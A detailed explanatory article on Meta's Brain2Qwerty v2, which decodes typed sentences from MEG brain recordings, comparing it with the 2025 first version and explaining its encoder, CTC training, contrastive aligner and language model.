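# Brain2Qwerty v2: Meta's system for decoding typed sentences from brain recordings made outside the skull

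## What is Brain2Qwerty v2, and how is its accuracy measured?

Brain2Qwerty v2 is a research system that reconstructs typed sentences from the magnetic field of the typist's brain. Sensors outside the head record the field while the person types, and a chain of neural networks turns the recording into text. It is a brain-computer interface, a system that converts brain activity into text, speech or commands for a machine. The interfaces that produce the most accurate text use electrodes surgically placed on or in the brain, while Brain2Qwerty needs no surgery. Its developers hope it will lead to a way for people who can no longer speak or move after a brain injury to communicate, but so far only healthy volunteers have used it.

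### The release of June 2026

Meta announced the system on 29 June 2026. FAIR, the company's AI research laboratory, developed it with academic partners in Spain and France. The neuroscientist Jean-Rémi King leads FAIR's long-running programme on decoding brain activity. Road to VR's *Meta’s Brain AI Takes a Step Closer to Telepathy* has the fullest list of partners: in Spain, the Basque Center on Cognition, Brain and Language (BCBL) in San Sebastián; and in France, the universities PSL, Paris Cité, Paris-Saclay and Lille, the national research bodies CNRS, Inria and CEA, and the Adolphe de Rothschild hospital foundation.

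Zhang, Levy and colleagues' *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (2026), which has twelve authors, describes the system. It appeared as a preprint, before a journal had accepted it. Researchers were still citing it as a preprint in September 2026, including the organisers of an Oxford-led contest in decoding words from brain recordings, in *The 2026 PNPL Competition* (2026). The journal *Nature Neuroscience* published the paper on the first version in June 2026.

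Meta released the full training code for both versions with its announcement, *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026). BCBL released the dataset behind the first version as *DECOMEG*. The dataset is about 262 gigabytes and contains raw brain signals from Spanish-speaking volunteers, with logs of when each key was pressed. It includes about 21.5 hours of magnetic recordings and 17.7 hours of electrical recordings. BCBL left out the brain scans, videos and eye-tracking data because they could have identified the volunteers directly. The licence allows only non-commercial use.

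The second version's recordings do not seem to be public yet. According to DoNews' *Meta发布非侵入式脑机接口Brain2Qwerty v2* (2026), a machine-written news brief from the day after the announcement, they will be released once a journal formally accepts the paper. *Text Without Typing*, a summary in the AI newsletter The Batch, likewise describes only the first version's data as open. An outside laboratory can therefore retrain the first version on the original data, but to check the second version's accuracy it would have to record its own volunteers, for ten hours each to match the study.

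### How sensors outside the head pick up brain activity

The recording technique is magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by electric currents in the brain. When one nerve cell signals to another, charged particles flow into the receiving cell and along its branches, creating a tiny current. The magnetic field from a single cell is far too weak for any sensor to detect. Around 50,000 cells have to be active together, with their currents pointing in roughly the same direction, to produce a measurable field.

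The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, meets this condition. Its pyramidal cells stand side by side at right angles to its surface, so their currents add up. Cells in the walls of the folds contribute most, because their currents run parallel to the scalp and produce a field that extends outside the head. The brief electrical spikes that nerve cells send down their output fibres contribute almost nothing, because the currents in a spike flow in opposite directions and their fields cancel.

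The same activity also produces voltages on the scalp, which electroencephalography (EEG) measures with electrodes on the skin. Bone conducts electricity poorly, so current spreads sideways beneath the skull before some of it leaks through, and the voltage from a small active patch of cortex is spread over a wide area of the scalp. The magnetic field weakens with distance, but bone and skin barely distort its shape.

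MEG still gives a blurred picture of the brain. Each sensor sits a few centimetres from the cortex and adds up the fields of many regions, and infinitely many arrangements of currents inside the head could produce the same readings. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) describes both MEG and EEG signals as weak and spatially blurred. This is a serious problem for a neurologist trying to find the source of a seizure. It matters less for Brain2Qwerty, whose networks work directly on the sensor signals without locating their sources. For the decoding to work, different letters must produce different signals, wherever in the brain those signals originate.

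The greater practical obstacle is that the signal is so weak. Cortical activity produces a magnetic field of about 10 femtotesla at the sensors (a femtotesla is a millionth of a billionth of a tesla, the standard unit of magnetic field strength). Magnetic noise in a city, from power lines, machinery and traffic, is around 100 million femtotesla, ten million times as strong. The Earth's magnetic field is hundreds of times stronger than that noise.

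For this reason the scanner stands in a room with nested walls of aluminium and a nickel-iron alloy. Rapidly changing fields from outside create opposing currents in the aluminium, while the alloy draws in slower fields and carries them around the interior. The conventional sensors are superconducting and work only at about −270 °C, so a helmet-shaped flask of liquid helium cools about 300 of them. Newer sensors are much smaller and work at room temperature, but they also need magnetic shielding, according to Road to VR. Shielding doesn't block interference from magnetic objects inside the room, such as the steel springs in an ordinary keyboard, so the researchers used a custom keyboard with silver springs for the first study.

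### MEG compared with other ways of recording the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (functional MRI) tracks the oxygen-rich blood that flows towards active brain tissue. It locates activity to within millimetres, but the blood takes seconds to respond. *Towards Decoding Individual Words from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) explains that every word within a window of several seconds affects each image, which prevents a decoder from separating one word from the next. The problem is worse for typing. The magnetic part of *DECOMEG* has about 193,000 characters in 21.5 hours, or two to three a second, so a blood response of five seconds would cover about a dozen key presses. The MEG scanner in that study took 1,000 readings a second from each sensor, or about 400 per character.

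Surgical electrodes avoid both the blurring and the delay because they touch the tissue that produces the signal. Some lie on the brain's surface. Others, like the chips in Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, sit inside the brain and pick up the activity of nearby neurons. Implanting them requires surgery, which carries a risk of bleeding in the brain and infection, and an implant may work less well over the years. *Thought-deciphering via EEG-to-text alignment* (2026) adds that implants are costly and suit only a small subset of people who have trouble communicating.

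| Technique | What it records | Speed | Spatial detail | Risk and setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | Voltages on the scalp | Milliseconds | Centimetres | No surgery; a portable cap |
| MEG | Magnetic field outside the head | Milliseconds | Usually finer than EEG, much coarser than an implant | No surgery; a shielded room |
| Functional MRI | Changes in blood oxygen | Seconds | Millimetres | No surgery; the person lies still in a large magnet |
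| Surgical electrodes | Voltages on or in the cortex | Milliseconds or less | Single neurons to patches of a few millimetres, but only near the electrodes | Brain surgery, with risks of bleeding and infection |

Of the techniques that need no surgery, EEG is by far the easiest to use, but MEG gives a better signal for decoding typed sentences. The first version of Brain2Qwerty worked with both, and the second uses only MEG.

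### Counting the errors

The main measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER), which comes from speech recognition. It compares the decoded sentence with the correct one and counts the corrections that would turn the first into the second:

WER = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct sentence

A substitution is a wrong word in place of the right one, a deletion is a missing word, and an insertion is an extra word. If the two sentences can be lined up in several ways, the count uses the one with the fewest errors. The character error rate (CER) uses the same formula with characters instead of words.

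Suppose someone types "the train leaves at noon" and the system produces "the rain leaves at noon". One of the five words is wrong, so the WER is 20 percent. One of the 24 characters, counting spaces, is missing, so the CER is about 4 percent. Neither figure reflects how much the mistake matters. A reader would probably guess that "rain" should be "train". If the system had produced "the train leaves at nine", the WER would still be 20 percent, but the sentence would make sense and mislead the reader about the time. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report a semantic error rate, which measures how far the meaning of the decoded sentence is from that of the original.

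The WER is usually higher than the CER, because one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong. With one wrong letter in each of its five words, the train sentence would have a CER of 21 percent and a WER of 100 percent. The first version's average CER was 29 percent from MEG, according to Dolan (2026) in *Scientists at Meta decode typed sentences from brain activity*, and 65 percent from EEG, according to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*. At a CER of 29 percent, only about 18 percent of five-letter words would be entirely correct if errors fell at random (0.71⁵). Real errors cluster, so more words than this are correct. The first stage of Brain2Qwerty v2, taken alone, has a CER of 28 percent and a WER of 55 percent.

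In its announcement, Meta reports word accuracy, which is 100 percent minus the WER, so a WER of 39 percent is a word accuracy of 61 percent. Word accuracy can fall below zero because inserted words count as errors. If the correct sentence has two words and the system produces five wrong ones, it has made two substitutions and three insertions, for a WER of 250 percent and a word accuracy of minus 150 percent. Meta also puts "other non-invasive methods" at 8 percent word accuracy. This is a WER of 92 percent, which matches the 92 to 94 percent that The Decoder reports for an earlier study with functional MRI, so Meta's figure may come from that study.

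Other research groups publish similar-looking percentages that measure something else. Yang and Duan (2026), in *Technical Report on RUNE*, report a "Top-10 balanced accuracy" of 64 percent for a system that also decodes words from MEG. "Top-10" means an answer counts as right if the correct word is among the system's ten best guesses, and "balanced" means rare words weigh as much as common ones. The choice of measure makes a large difference. In *The 2026 PNPL Competition*, one reference system, choosing among 50 words, scores 73 percent by the top-10 rule and 26 percent when only its first guess counts. Random guessing would score 20 percent and 2 percent, respectively.

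Even two word error rates are comparable only if the tasks are alike, and vocabulary size matters a great deal. The survey *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) lists a 2023 study in which a computer turned attempted speech into text, using electrodes in one person's cortex. The WER was 9.1 percent with a vocabulary of 50 words and 23.8 percent with 125,000. Jayalath and Parker Jones use MEG to decode words that a person heard rather than typed. Their WER of 36.6 percent is slightly lower than Meta's 39, but their system chooses from 92 candidates, is given the start time of each word and the number of words, and combines five recordings of every word. With one recording per word, its WER is 65.6 percent.

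Brain2Qwerty v2 had an average word error rate of 39 percent across nine healthy volunteers, and 22 percent for the best of them. The volunteers heard each sentence in English, paused, and typed it from memory on a real keyboard without seeing the text on a screen.

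## What did the first version do, and what did the second study add?

*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (Lévy, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint that Meta released on 6 February 2025, presented the first version of Brain2Qwerty. Volunteers typed sentences from a small Spanish set, and the decoder received the exact time of every key press along with the brain signal. The second study made the task harder by removing both of these aids.

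### The typing experiment of 2025

The researchers recruited 35 healthy, right-handed native Spanish speakers at the BCBL in San Sebastián. Their average age was about 32, and roughly three quarters were women. To qualify, they had to type dictated words with at least 80 percent accuracy on a keyboard hidden under a cardboard box. Twenty people typed during EEG recordings and twenty during MEG recordings, with five people in both groups. One person in the MEG group had a metal implant, which disturbs the magnetic signal, so *DECOMEG* reports usable MEG data from 19 people. Three of them returned for more sessions.

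In each trial, a screen showed the volunteer a sentence one word at a time, in capitals, with each word displayed for about half a second. After the last word, a cross appeared for 1.5 seconds, and when it vanished the volunteer typed the sentence from memory. Volunteers could not use the backspace key, and no letters appeared as they typed.

The typists saw a small black square in the middle of the screen, which turned ten degrees with every key press. It was meant to keep their eyes still. People who watch their own text appear move their eyes along the line, and these movements produce electrical and magnetic signals. A network could have used those signals to work out how far the typist had got, without using brain activity.

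The keyboard with silver springs was a modified version of one that the company HybridMojo makes for MRI scanners. It stood on a stable platform 70 centimetres from the sensors so that people could type in a natural position.

The researchers recorded each person for an average of 0.88 hours with EEG or 0.93 hours with MEG. They collected about 4,000 typed sentences with EEG and 5,100 with MEG. The volunteers typed 152 characters, or roughly 30 words, a minute and took 5.7 seconds per sentence. At that pace, typing 5,100 sentences takes about eight hours, so most of the 21.5 hours of MEG recordings must consist of reading, waiting and breaks.

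All of these sentences came from a set of only 128, so each one occurs about 40 times in the MEG data. They are five to eight words long, and many are grammatical but odd, such as "La silla ocasiona las lesiones" (the chair causes the injuries). The end of such a sentence is hard to guess from its beginning.

Because the sentences were repeated so often, a random division of the recordings would have put nearly every test sentence in the training data as well, typed by someone else, and the network could have memorised it. The researchers instead divided the sentences themselves, using 80 percent for training, 10 percent for tuning the system and 10 percent for the final test. They also measured how much vocabulary the sentences shared and kept similar ones in the same group, so that the test set contained no near-copies of training sentences. The final test set had only about 13 of the 128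 sentences. The main scores come from one such division, although the researchers repeated the procedure with several others to analyse individual sentences.

### Three modules, from signal to sentence

Before decoding, the researchers filtered out everything faster than 20 cycles a second and reduced the signal to 50 readings a second. They then cut out a 500-millisecond window for each key press, from 200 milliseconds before it to 300 milliseconds after. Each window holds 7,650 numbers, with 25 readings from each of 306 MEG sensors. The system uses these numbers to choose one of 29 categories: the 26 letters, the space, one category for all digits and one for all other characters.

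The first module is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along a signal to pick out recurring patterns. It first weights the sensors by their position around the head. A layer with separate settings for each volunteer then compensates for differences between people, and eight blocks of filters follow. Finally, the module condenses the whole window into 2,048 numbers.

These go to a transformer, a type of network that relates the items in a sequence to one another. The convolutional module handles each key press separately, but the transformer processes all the key presses in a sentence together, so the evidence for one letter can influence the prediction of its neighbours. It outputs a probability for each of the 29 categories at each position. The researchers trained the two modules together on data from all the volunteers. The modules have about 400 million adjustable parameters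 in total, and training took around 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

The last module is an n-gram model, which scores short runs of characters by how often they occur in text. This one is a 9-gram model, so it works with runs of up to nine characters, and the researchers built it from the Spanish Wikipedia. It has no access to the brain signal. At each position the system adds the two kinds of evidence:

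score of a character = log-probability from the transformer + 5 × score from the n-gram model, given the preceding characters

The researchers chose the weight of 5 by trying a range of values. The system keeps the 30 best partial sentences at each step and picks the best one at the end, because a letter that seems unlikely at first may fit once the next few letters are in place.

The decoding of one MEG sentence, "Las teorías reducen los números" (the theories reduce the numbers), shows how much each module contributed:

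| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Typed by the volunteer | LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS |
| Convolutional module alone | LAS TANGPAS RE UDNNDL SLINDIIS |
| With the transformer | LAS GEOOLAS REDICEN LOS NUMEIOS |
| With the n-gram model | LAS TEORIAS REDUCEN LOS NUMEROS |

A Spanish speaker could guess most of the sentence from the second stage's output, and the n-gram model had only a few letters to correct. It sometimes corrected the volunteer's own typing mistakes too, which improved its score because the researchers compared the output with the sentence the volunteer was supposed to type.

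### The scores, and why there are two sets of them

In the preprint, the average character error rate was 32 percent with MEG (19 to 45 percent across participants) and 67 percent with EEG (61 to 71 percent). Most of the EEG output was incomprehensible. In one of the better examples, "La presencia de los tipos impone los retos" was decoded as "La declarada de los celos eran a los actos", which consists of real Spanish words but has little to do with the original.

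Lévy and colleagues also trained EEGNet, a small network that researchers often use in brain-computer interfaces, on the same recordings. Its error rate was 2.25 times Brain2Qwerty's on the MEG recordings, but only 1.14 times on the EEG recordings. The more powerful network therefore helped much more with MEG, which gave the better signal, than with EEG.

The decoder was most accurate on words and letters that were common in its training data. Before the n-gram model's corrections, the CER for MEG was 17 percent on determiners such as "la" and "los", and 68 percent on words that did not occur in the training sentences. Accuracy was no better than chance for the letters z, k and w, each of which made up less than 0.1 percent of the text. These results matter for practical use because people who want to communicate will use more than a few hundred familiar words.

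*Noninvasive decoding of typed sentences from human brain activity*, the final article in *Nature Neuroscience*, has slightly lower average CERs than the preprint, at 29 percent with MEG and 65 percent with EEG. The best participant's CER fell from 19 to 18 percent, according to i-SCOOP's *Brain2Qwerty v2 turns brain activity into typed sentences*. The most likely explanation is that the researchers retrained the decoder on the same recordings. The cohort stayed the same size, but i-SCOOP gives a training time of 18 hours on a different graphics processor and a 2.5-fold advantage over EEGNet, compared with 2.25-fold in the preprint. Both sets of figures are still in circulation, and the gap between MEG and EEG is about the same in each.

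### Why the first version needed the time of every key press

The recording had to be cut into windows before decoding, one per key press, using times from the keyboard's log. This made the problem much simpler, because the decoder did not have to detect whether the person was typing or pausing, or work out how many characters the sentence had. It returned one character per window, so it could easily choose a wrong letter but had little opportunity to skip one or add an extra one.

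The log is available in a laboratory because healthy people press real keys. A completely paralysed person could not do this, so there would be no log to mark the windows. The preprint lists this among the obstacles to clinical use. Another is that the transformer and the n-gram model worked on whole sentences, so they could not run until the typist had finished.

The timing of key presses might also have revealed some information about the letters. At 152 characters a minute, there is a key press about every 0.4 seconds, so neighbouring half-second windows share some readings. A network can use this overlap to work out the interval between two key presses. That interval is a clue to the letters, since some pairs of keys are quicker to type than others.

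This suspicion had a precedent. Jayalath and Parker Jones examined d'Ascoli and colleagues' method for decoding words from listeners' brain activity, which also used overlapping windows. They replaced the recordings with artificial signals that contained no brain activity, and cut the windows at the true start of each word. The network still reached 22.0 percent accuracy on the 50 most frequent words, compared with 22.3 percent with real MEG, because it had learned to tell words apart largely by their length.

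They then ran the same check on the first version of Brain2Qwerty. Its balanced accuracy was 6.8 percent with artificial signals and 34.9 percent with real MEG, compared with 3.45 percent for random guessing. The timing of the windows therefore carries a little information about the letters, but far too little to explain the decoder's performance. This evidence is valuable because it comes from an outside group that had just found a serious flaw in a closely related method.

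### The second study

For Brain2Qwerty v2, Zhang and colleagues recorded fewer people for much longer. Nine volunteers each spent ten hours in the MEG scanner, and together they typed about 22,000 sentences. They heard the sentences instead of reading them, but this change probably matters less than it might seem, because the decoder works on the signal from the typing phase. The study included no EEG recordings.

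In the second study, volunteers typed about 2,400 sentences each on average, compared with roughly 260 in the MEG part of the first. The tenfold increase mentioned in press reports is per person. The total dataset grew only about fourfold, from 21.5 to 90 hours, because there were half as many people. Meta describes the volunteers as "actively typing" during their ten hours, but 22,000 sentences in 90 hours is one every 15 seconds, the same pace as in 2025. Presumably they spent much of that time listening and waiting, as in the first study.

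The sentences were also far more varied than the 128 in the first study, according to The Decoder. The new system doesn't use the keyboard's log, so it has to find the characters in a continuous stretch of signal, which is considerably harder. The researchers attribute its success at this to the larger and more varied dataset.

| | First study (2025) | Second study (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 35 healthy adults: 20 with EEG, 20 with MEG, 5 of them with both | 9 healthy adults, all with MEG |
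| Language | Spanish, the volunteers' native language | English |
| Recording time per person | 0.88 hours (EEG), 0.93 hours (MEG) | 10 hours |
| Total recording time | 17.7 hours (EEG), 21.5 hours (MEG) | About 90 hours |
| Sentences typed | About 4,000 (EEG), 5,100 (MEG) | About 22,000 |
| Variety | 128 different sentences of 5 to 8 words | Much greater |
| Presentation | On a screen, word by word, then a pause of 1.5 seconds | Spoken, then a short pause |
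| Text visible while typing | No | No |
| Key-press times | Necessary as an input | Not an input |
| Language model | 9-gram character model | Fine-tuned large language model |
| Average error | CER of 29 percent (MEG), 65 percent (EEG) | WER of 39 percent (MEG) |

*Text Without Typing* gives the language of the second study as English, but neither Meta's announcement nor the paper's abstract says where the nine volunteers were recorded or whether English was their native language. The partners listed in *Text Without Typing* include the BCBL and several French institutions, so the list doesn't establish where the recordings took place. If the volunteers were typing in a second language, they probably typed more slowly and hesitated more than native speakers would, and the accuracy figures might not apply to people typing in their native language.

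The abstract and the announcement also don't describe how the researchers separated the training sentences from the test sentences. Because they trained the system on all nine people together, one volunteer's recording of a sentence could have been used for training and another's recording of the same sentence for testing. The system could then have learned the wording during training. A large language model fine-tuned on the training sentences is especially good at memorising them. The first study ruled this problem out by keeping all copies of a sentence in the same group. The second study's scores avoid it only if that study took a similar precaution.

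Several news reports have filled such gaps with details of the earlier experiment. InfoQ's *Meta's Noninvasive Brain–Computer Interface Brain2Qwerty Achieves 61% Accuracy* (2026) reports that the new system works with EEG or MEG and that volunteers were shown the sentences, and it gives error rates of 29 and 65 percent. These details all come from the first study. i-SCOOP likewise attributes the first study's 35 Spanish typists and 9-gram model to Brain2Qwerty v2. Any report that gives an EEG score for the second version has confused the two studies.

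### Comparing the two versions

The second version made a real advance by nearly matching the first version's character error rate (CER) on a harder task. Its finished sentences have a CER of 31 percent, according to The Decoder, compared with 29 percent for the first version with MEG. The first version was given the time of each key press and had to handle only a few hundred different words, while the second works without those times and on much more varied sentences.

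The word error rates are harder to compare, because the 2025 preprint scored its decoder by characters. InfoQ calls the new word error rate nearly twice as good as the old one but gives no figure for the first version. *Text Without Typing* gives 43 percent, which would make the improvement to 39 percent look small. This seems to be a misreading, because The Decoder and *Myovox* (2026), a paper on decoding speech from the muscles of the face, both describe 43 percent as the result of combining the new encoder with an n-gram model. The difference between 43 and 39 percent therefore measures what the large language model adds to the new system, not how the complete first version would have performed on the new recordings.

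More training data certainly helped the second version, but the researchers also replaced the language model, redesigned the network, and changed the language and the sentences. Because they made these changes at once, the overall scores cannot show how much of the progress came from the data. The scores therefore cannot confirm a claim by Tory Green, a co-founder of the computing company io.net, who wrote in a post quoted by InfoQ that the jump between the versions came almost entirely from having ten times more training data.

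## How does the system turn a brain recording into a sentence?

Brain2Qwerty v2 has three parts. An encoder turns the MEG signal into characters, an aligner combines the encoder's representations of those characters into words, and a large language model (LLM) writes the finished sentence. *Text Without Typing* describes what each part receives and how it learns:

| Part | Input | Output | Goal of its training |
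|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The MEG signal from the typing phase | Characters, and a list of numbers representing each one | Make the correct text probable |
| Aligner | The encoder's representations of the characters | One list of numbers per word | Match the LLM's own representation of the right word |
| LLM (Qwen3-4B) | The characters and the word representations | The finished sentence | Write the correct sentence |

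Suppose a volunteer types "the train leaves at noon". At the average typing speed in the first study, the 24 characters take about nine and a half seconds. During that time, the system receives a continuous stream of readings with no markers to show where one key press ends and the next begins.

### The encoder

The encoder begins with a convolutional network, as in the first version. This network produces a vector for each time step, a list of numbers that summarises the signal around that moment.

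These vectors go to a Conformer, a type of network that Google researchers introduced for speech recognition in 2020. Speech recognition poses a similar problem, because the sound is continuous and nobody has marked where each letter begins. A Conformer is a stack of similar blocks that each combine self-attention with convolution.

Self-attention is the central operation of a transformer. It replaces the vector at each time step with a weighted average over the whole recording:

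new vector at step i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ × vⱼ

Here vⱼ is a transformed copy of the vector at step j, and the weights aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The network calculates the weights from the vectors, so a step can give a large weight to a distant moment that helps to interpret it and little or no weight to the rest. Convolution combines each step only with its near neighbours and uses the same filter everywhere.

Decoding typed sentences requires both fine local detail and several seconds of context. At two to three characters a second, the signals from neighbouring key presses overlap, so the system needs the local detail to separate them. The context helps because the letters of a word and the words of a sentence constrain one another. The first version already combined convolution with a transformer, but its transformer received one item per key press. The Conformer receives one item per time step, so it also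 has to work out which steps contain a key press.

*MEGConformer* (2025) had already applied this type of network to MEG, to classify speech and its individual sounds. In *Myovox*, replacing an encoder that used only the past signal at each moment with a four-layer Conformer that could use the whole sentence cut the word error rate from 40.6 to 26.1 percent, without using sound recordings in training. But *Myovox* decodes muscle signals from a single speaker, and the replacement changed both the type of network and the amount of signal available to it, so there is little reason to expect the same gain from MEG.

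The encoder's last layer turns the vector at each time step into probabilities, one for each character and one for a "blank" symbol that means "no new character here".

### Learning without key-press times

A network learns by comparing its output with a correct answer. The first version was trained with a known letter for every window, but the second is trained with only the sentence as a whole. The train sentence has 24 characters, and it spans about 470 time steps if the encoder produces 50 sets of probabilities a second, the rate at which the first version sampled the signal. The training data doesn't show which time steps belong to which character.

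According to *Myovox*, Zhang and colleagues solved this problem with connectionist temporal classification (CTC), a training method that Alex Graves and colleagues published in 2006. CTC adds up the probabilities of all the assignments that would produce the correct text, rather than trying to find the one right assignment.

A labelling gives every time step one symbol, either a character or the blank. Merging neighbouring copies of the same symbol and then deleting the blanks collapses the labelling into text. With "–" for the blank, "n n – o o" collapses to "no". The blank also makes double letters possible, since "n o o n" collapses to "non" but "n o – o n" collapses to "noon".

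The probability of a text is the sum over all the labellings that collapse to it:

P(text | recording) = Σ p₁(s₁) × p₂(s₂) × … × p_T(s_T)

Each labelling is a sequence of symbols s₁, s₂, …, s_T, where T is the number of time steps, and p_t(s_t) is the probability the encoder assigns to symbol s_t at step t.

Take a recording with only three time steps, in which the person typed "no", and suppose that the encoder produces these probabilities:

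| Symbol | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| – (blank) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Three symbols and three steps allow 27 labellings, and five of them collapse to "no":

| Labelling | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| n n o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| n o o | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.126 |
| – n o | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 | 0.063 |
| n – o | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.168 |
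| n o – | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.036 |
| **Total for "no"** | | **0.519** |

The most probable labelling has a probability of only 17 percent, but the five labellings that produce the text add up to 52 percent. The next most probable text, "o" on its own, has 20 percent. The five labellings place the key presses at different times, but adding their probabilities makes those differences irrelevant.

Training reduces the negative logarithm of this total, −ln 0.519 = 0.66, which would fall to zero if the encoder gave the correct text a probability of 1. Each adjustment makes all five labellings more probable, and those that are already probable influence it most. Over thousands of sentences, the labellings that fit best are those that put an n where the signal looks as it usually does when people type n, so the encoder learns the timing as a by-product of learning the text. The timing need not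 be exact, because CTC doesn't penalise an encoder for placing a character slightly before or after the real key press, as long as the order is right.

A full sentence has too many labellings to list. The train sentence, with 470 steps, has more than 10⁶⁵. CTC instead keeps one running total for each position in the text. In the three-step example, the labellings that have reached the n after two steps ("n n" and "– n") have a combined probability of 0.27, "n –" has 0.24 and "n o" has 0.18. An o at the third step completes all of these, which gives (0.27 + 0.24 + 0.18) × 0.7 = 0.483. A blank at the third step completes only "n o", which gives 0.18 × 0.2 = 0.036. These add up to 0.519, as before. The train sentence needs about 23,000 running totals, which a graphics processor can calculate very quickly.

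This method also removes the slight timing clues that Jayalath and Parker Jones found in the first version's windows. The second version can still use typing rhythm, but only as far as it is visible in the brain signal.

A drawback of CTC is that the encoder can skip characters or add extra ones, whereas the first version returned exactly one character per window. The blank makes skipping especially likely. In the train sentence, around 95 percent of the time steps have no new character, so a blank is the safest output at almost any moment and can outscore a faint signal for a letter. *Myovox* had this problem with its original encoder, in which the blank's probability peaked at about 0.92. Subtracting a fixed penalty from the blank's score reduced the word error rate from 77.6 to 60.6 percent on 200 sentences reserved for tuning, with no change to the network.

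CTC's other weakness is that it multiplies the probabilities from each time step as if the steps were independent. Suppose a two-step recording fits "to" and "at" equally well. The encoder can give t and a 50 percent each at the first step, and o and t 50 percent each at the second. CTC then gives 25 percent each to "to", "at", the non-word "ao" and the single letter "t", which is what "t t" collapses to. The encoder can't express that only "to" and "at" are possible, but a language model can rule out "ao" and "t".

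### The aligner

The encoder's characters form a readable text with errors, which the LLM could try to correct from the letters alone. As further evidence, the aligner gives the LLM a vector for each word, in the form the LLM uses to represent words.

An LLM first turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector, which in Qwen3-4B has 2,560 numbers. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors, so the vector for "train" is closer to the one for "bus" than to the one for "noon". The aligner is meant to produce vectors of this kind from the brain recording.

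According to *Text Without Typing*, it starts from the vectors that the encoder has produced for the characters. A simple neural network first transforms each of these. The aligner then splits the sequence wherever the encoder has predicted a space, and averages the vectors within each group:

word vector = (g(h₁) + g(h₂) + … + g(hₙ)) / n

Here h₁ to hₙ are the encoder's vectors for the n characters of the word, and g is the simple network. The system represents "train" as the average of five transformed vectors.

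The word vectors for "on" and "no" can differ even though an average ignores order, because the Conformer has already mixed information from the surrounding signal into every vector. The vector for an o at the start of a word can therefore differ from the vector for an o at the end. Wrong spaces are more damaging than averaging. If the encoder misses the space in "at noon", the aligner produces one vector for both words, and no English word matches it.

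The aligner learns by contrast. Training pulls each word vector towards the LLM's vector for the correct word and pushes it away from the vectors of other words. *Text Without Typing* describes this goal only in words. The usual formula for it, known as InfoNCE, is:

loss = −ln [ exp(sim(z, e₊) / τ) / Σₖ exp(sim(z, eₖ) / τ) ]

Here, z is the aligner's word vector, e₊ is the LLM's vector for the correct word, and the sum runs over every word in the comparison, including the correct one. The function sim measures how similar two vectors are, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. The temperature τ is a small number that controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss.

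Suppose the aligner's vector for "train" has a similarity of 0.8 to the LLM's "train", 0.5 to "rain" and 0.1 to "noon". With τ = 0.1, the value *Myovox* uses for its contrastive training, the fraction in the brackets is 0.95 and the loss is 0.05. If the similarity to "train" were only 0.6, the fraction would fall to 0.73 and the loss would rise to 0.32. Nearly all of the loss comes from "rain", so training mostly teaches the aligner to tell apart the words it is most likely to confuse.

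The contrastive loss penalises a blurred average of the targets, because a vector that is equally close to "train" and "rain" leaves the fraction at about one half. A simpler method would only minimise the distance between the aligner's vector and the correct one. *Myovox* explains that a network trained this way can produce such an average, which is fairly close to every target but lacks the details that distinguish them.

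Jean-Rémi King's group has used contrastive training on brain recordings for years. In *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings*, Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues (2022) trained a network to match the brain signals of 169 volunteers listening to speech with the vectors an AI model produced for the sound. Given three seconds of MEG, the network picked the right speech segment out of 1,594 in up to 44 percent of cases and ranked it in its top ten in up to 72.5 percent. By chance, it would be in the top ten less than 1 percent of the time. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings* describes a similar method that another group developed independently with functional MRI.

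The 2022 network could only choose from a list of existing segments. Brain2Qwerty v2 doesn't need a list when it decodes a new sentence, because the aligner passes its vectors to an LLM that can write any word.

According to *Text Without Typing*, the aligner learned only from words that the encoder had spelled correctly. A plausible reason is that after a missing or extra space, the third group of characters, for example, may no longer belong to the third word of the sentence, so the aligner would learn from the wrong pairs. A correctly spelled word is almost certainly paired with the right target. The drawback is that the aligner trains only on the easy words, while its output would be most useful to the LLM for words that the encoder has misspelled.

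The aligner may find a word's meaning in the brain signal, as Zhang and colleagues' statement that fine-tuned LLMs "extract semantic representations" could suggest, but its training doesn't require this. It could instead learn which LLM vector belongs to which sequence of finger movements, much as someone who can read the letters t-r-a-i-n can look up the word's meaning in a dictionary. The vectors it produces would then carry meaning even if the signal contained only information about movements.

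### The language model

Qwen3-4B, an LLM from the Chinese company Alibaba, writes the sentence. It has about four billion parameters, which is small for an LLM, and can run on a single graphics processor. It receives the encoder's characters as text, along with the aligner's word vectors.

An LLM can take in such vectors because it looks up a vector for each piece of text before processing it, and vectors from another source can be placed in the same sequence. Developers often connect images and sound to LLMs this way. Brain2Qwerty v2 appears to do the same, since its aligner is trained to produce vectors that resemble the LLM's own.

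The LLM then writes the sentence one piece at a time. It bases each piece on the characters, the word vectors and the pieces it has already written:

P(sentence | characters, vectors) = Πₖ P(wₖ | w₁, …, wₖ₋₁, characters, vectors)

Here wₖ is the k-th piece of the sentence. Suppose the encoder has produced "the rain leaves at noon". Every word is spelled correctly, so a spelling checker would accept it. But the LLM can draw on English usage, which favors "train" before "leaves at noon", and on the vector for the second word, which may be closer to "train" than to "rain". The encoder's text keeps only the most probable characters, whereas the word vector comes from the encoder's internal numbers, so it can preserve traces of a t that was slightly less probable than a blank.

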